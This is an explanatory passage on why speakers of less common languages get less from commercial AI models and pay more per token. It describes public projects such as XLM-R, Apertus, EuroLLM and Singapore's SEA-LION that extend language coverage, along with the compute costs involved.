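Speakers of less common languages often get less from a commercial model because pretraining included little text in their language. They may also pay more for the same work if the service charges by the token. In 2023, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that expressing the same content took up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others, so a message that costs one cent in one language could cost 15 cents in another.

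A shared model can still help, because it can apply what it learns from widely written languages to the others. Facebook researchers tested this with XLM-R, which they pretrained on text in 100 languages and released in 2019. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was 15.7 percentage points more accurate in Swahili than their earlier multilingual models, and 11.4 points more accurate in Urdu. They also trained it on much more text than those models, so transfer between languages does not explain the whole improvement.

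Public developers can give these languages more attention than their commercial value justifies. About 40% of Apertus's training data was not in English. The data covered more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people speak. The EuroLLM project used a Spanish supercomputer to pretrain a 9-billion-weight model on 4 trillion tokens, covering all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. At the prices used earlier, the computing would have cost about $500,000.

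Singapore's SEA-LION programme first pretrained small models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, then switched to adapting open-weight models from other developers. In November 2025, it released a version built on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba, which it trained further on about 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. At the same prices, the computing for that further training would cost about $43,000, while repeating Alibaba's pretraining on 36 trillion tokens would cost about $16 million.

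A public programme can use the savings to pay people to collect local texts, write test questions and check answers, which no foreign developer is likely to do as well. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Singapore could keep the model it has already adapted, but the programme would have to start its next version from another developer's model or pay for pretraining again.
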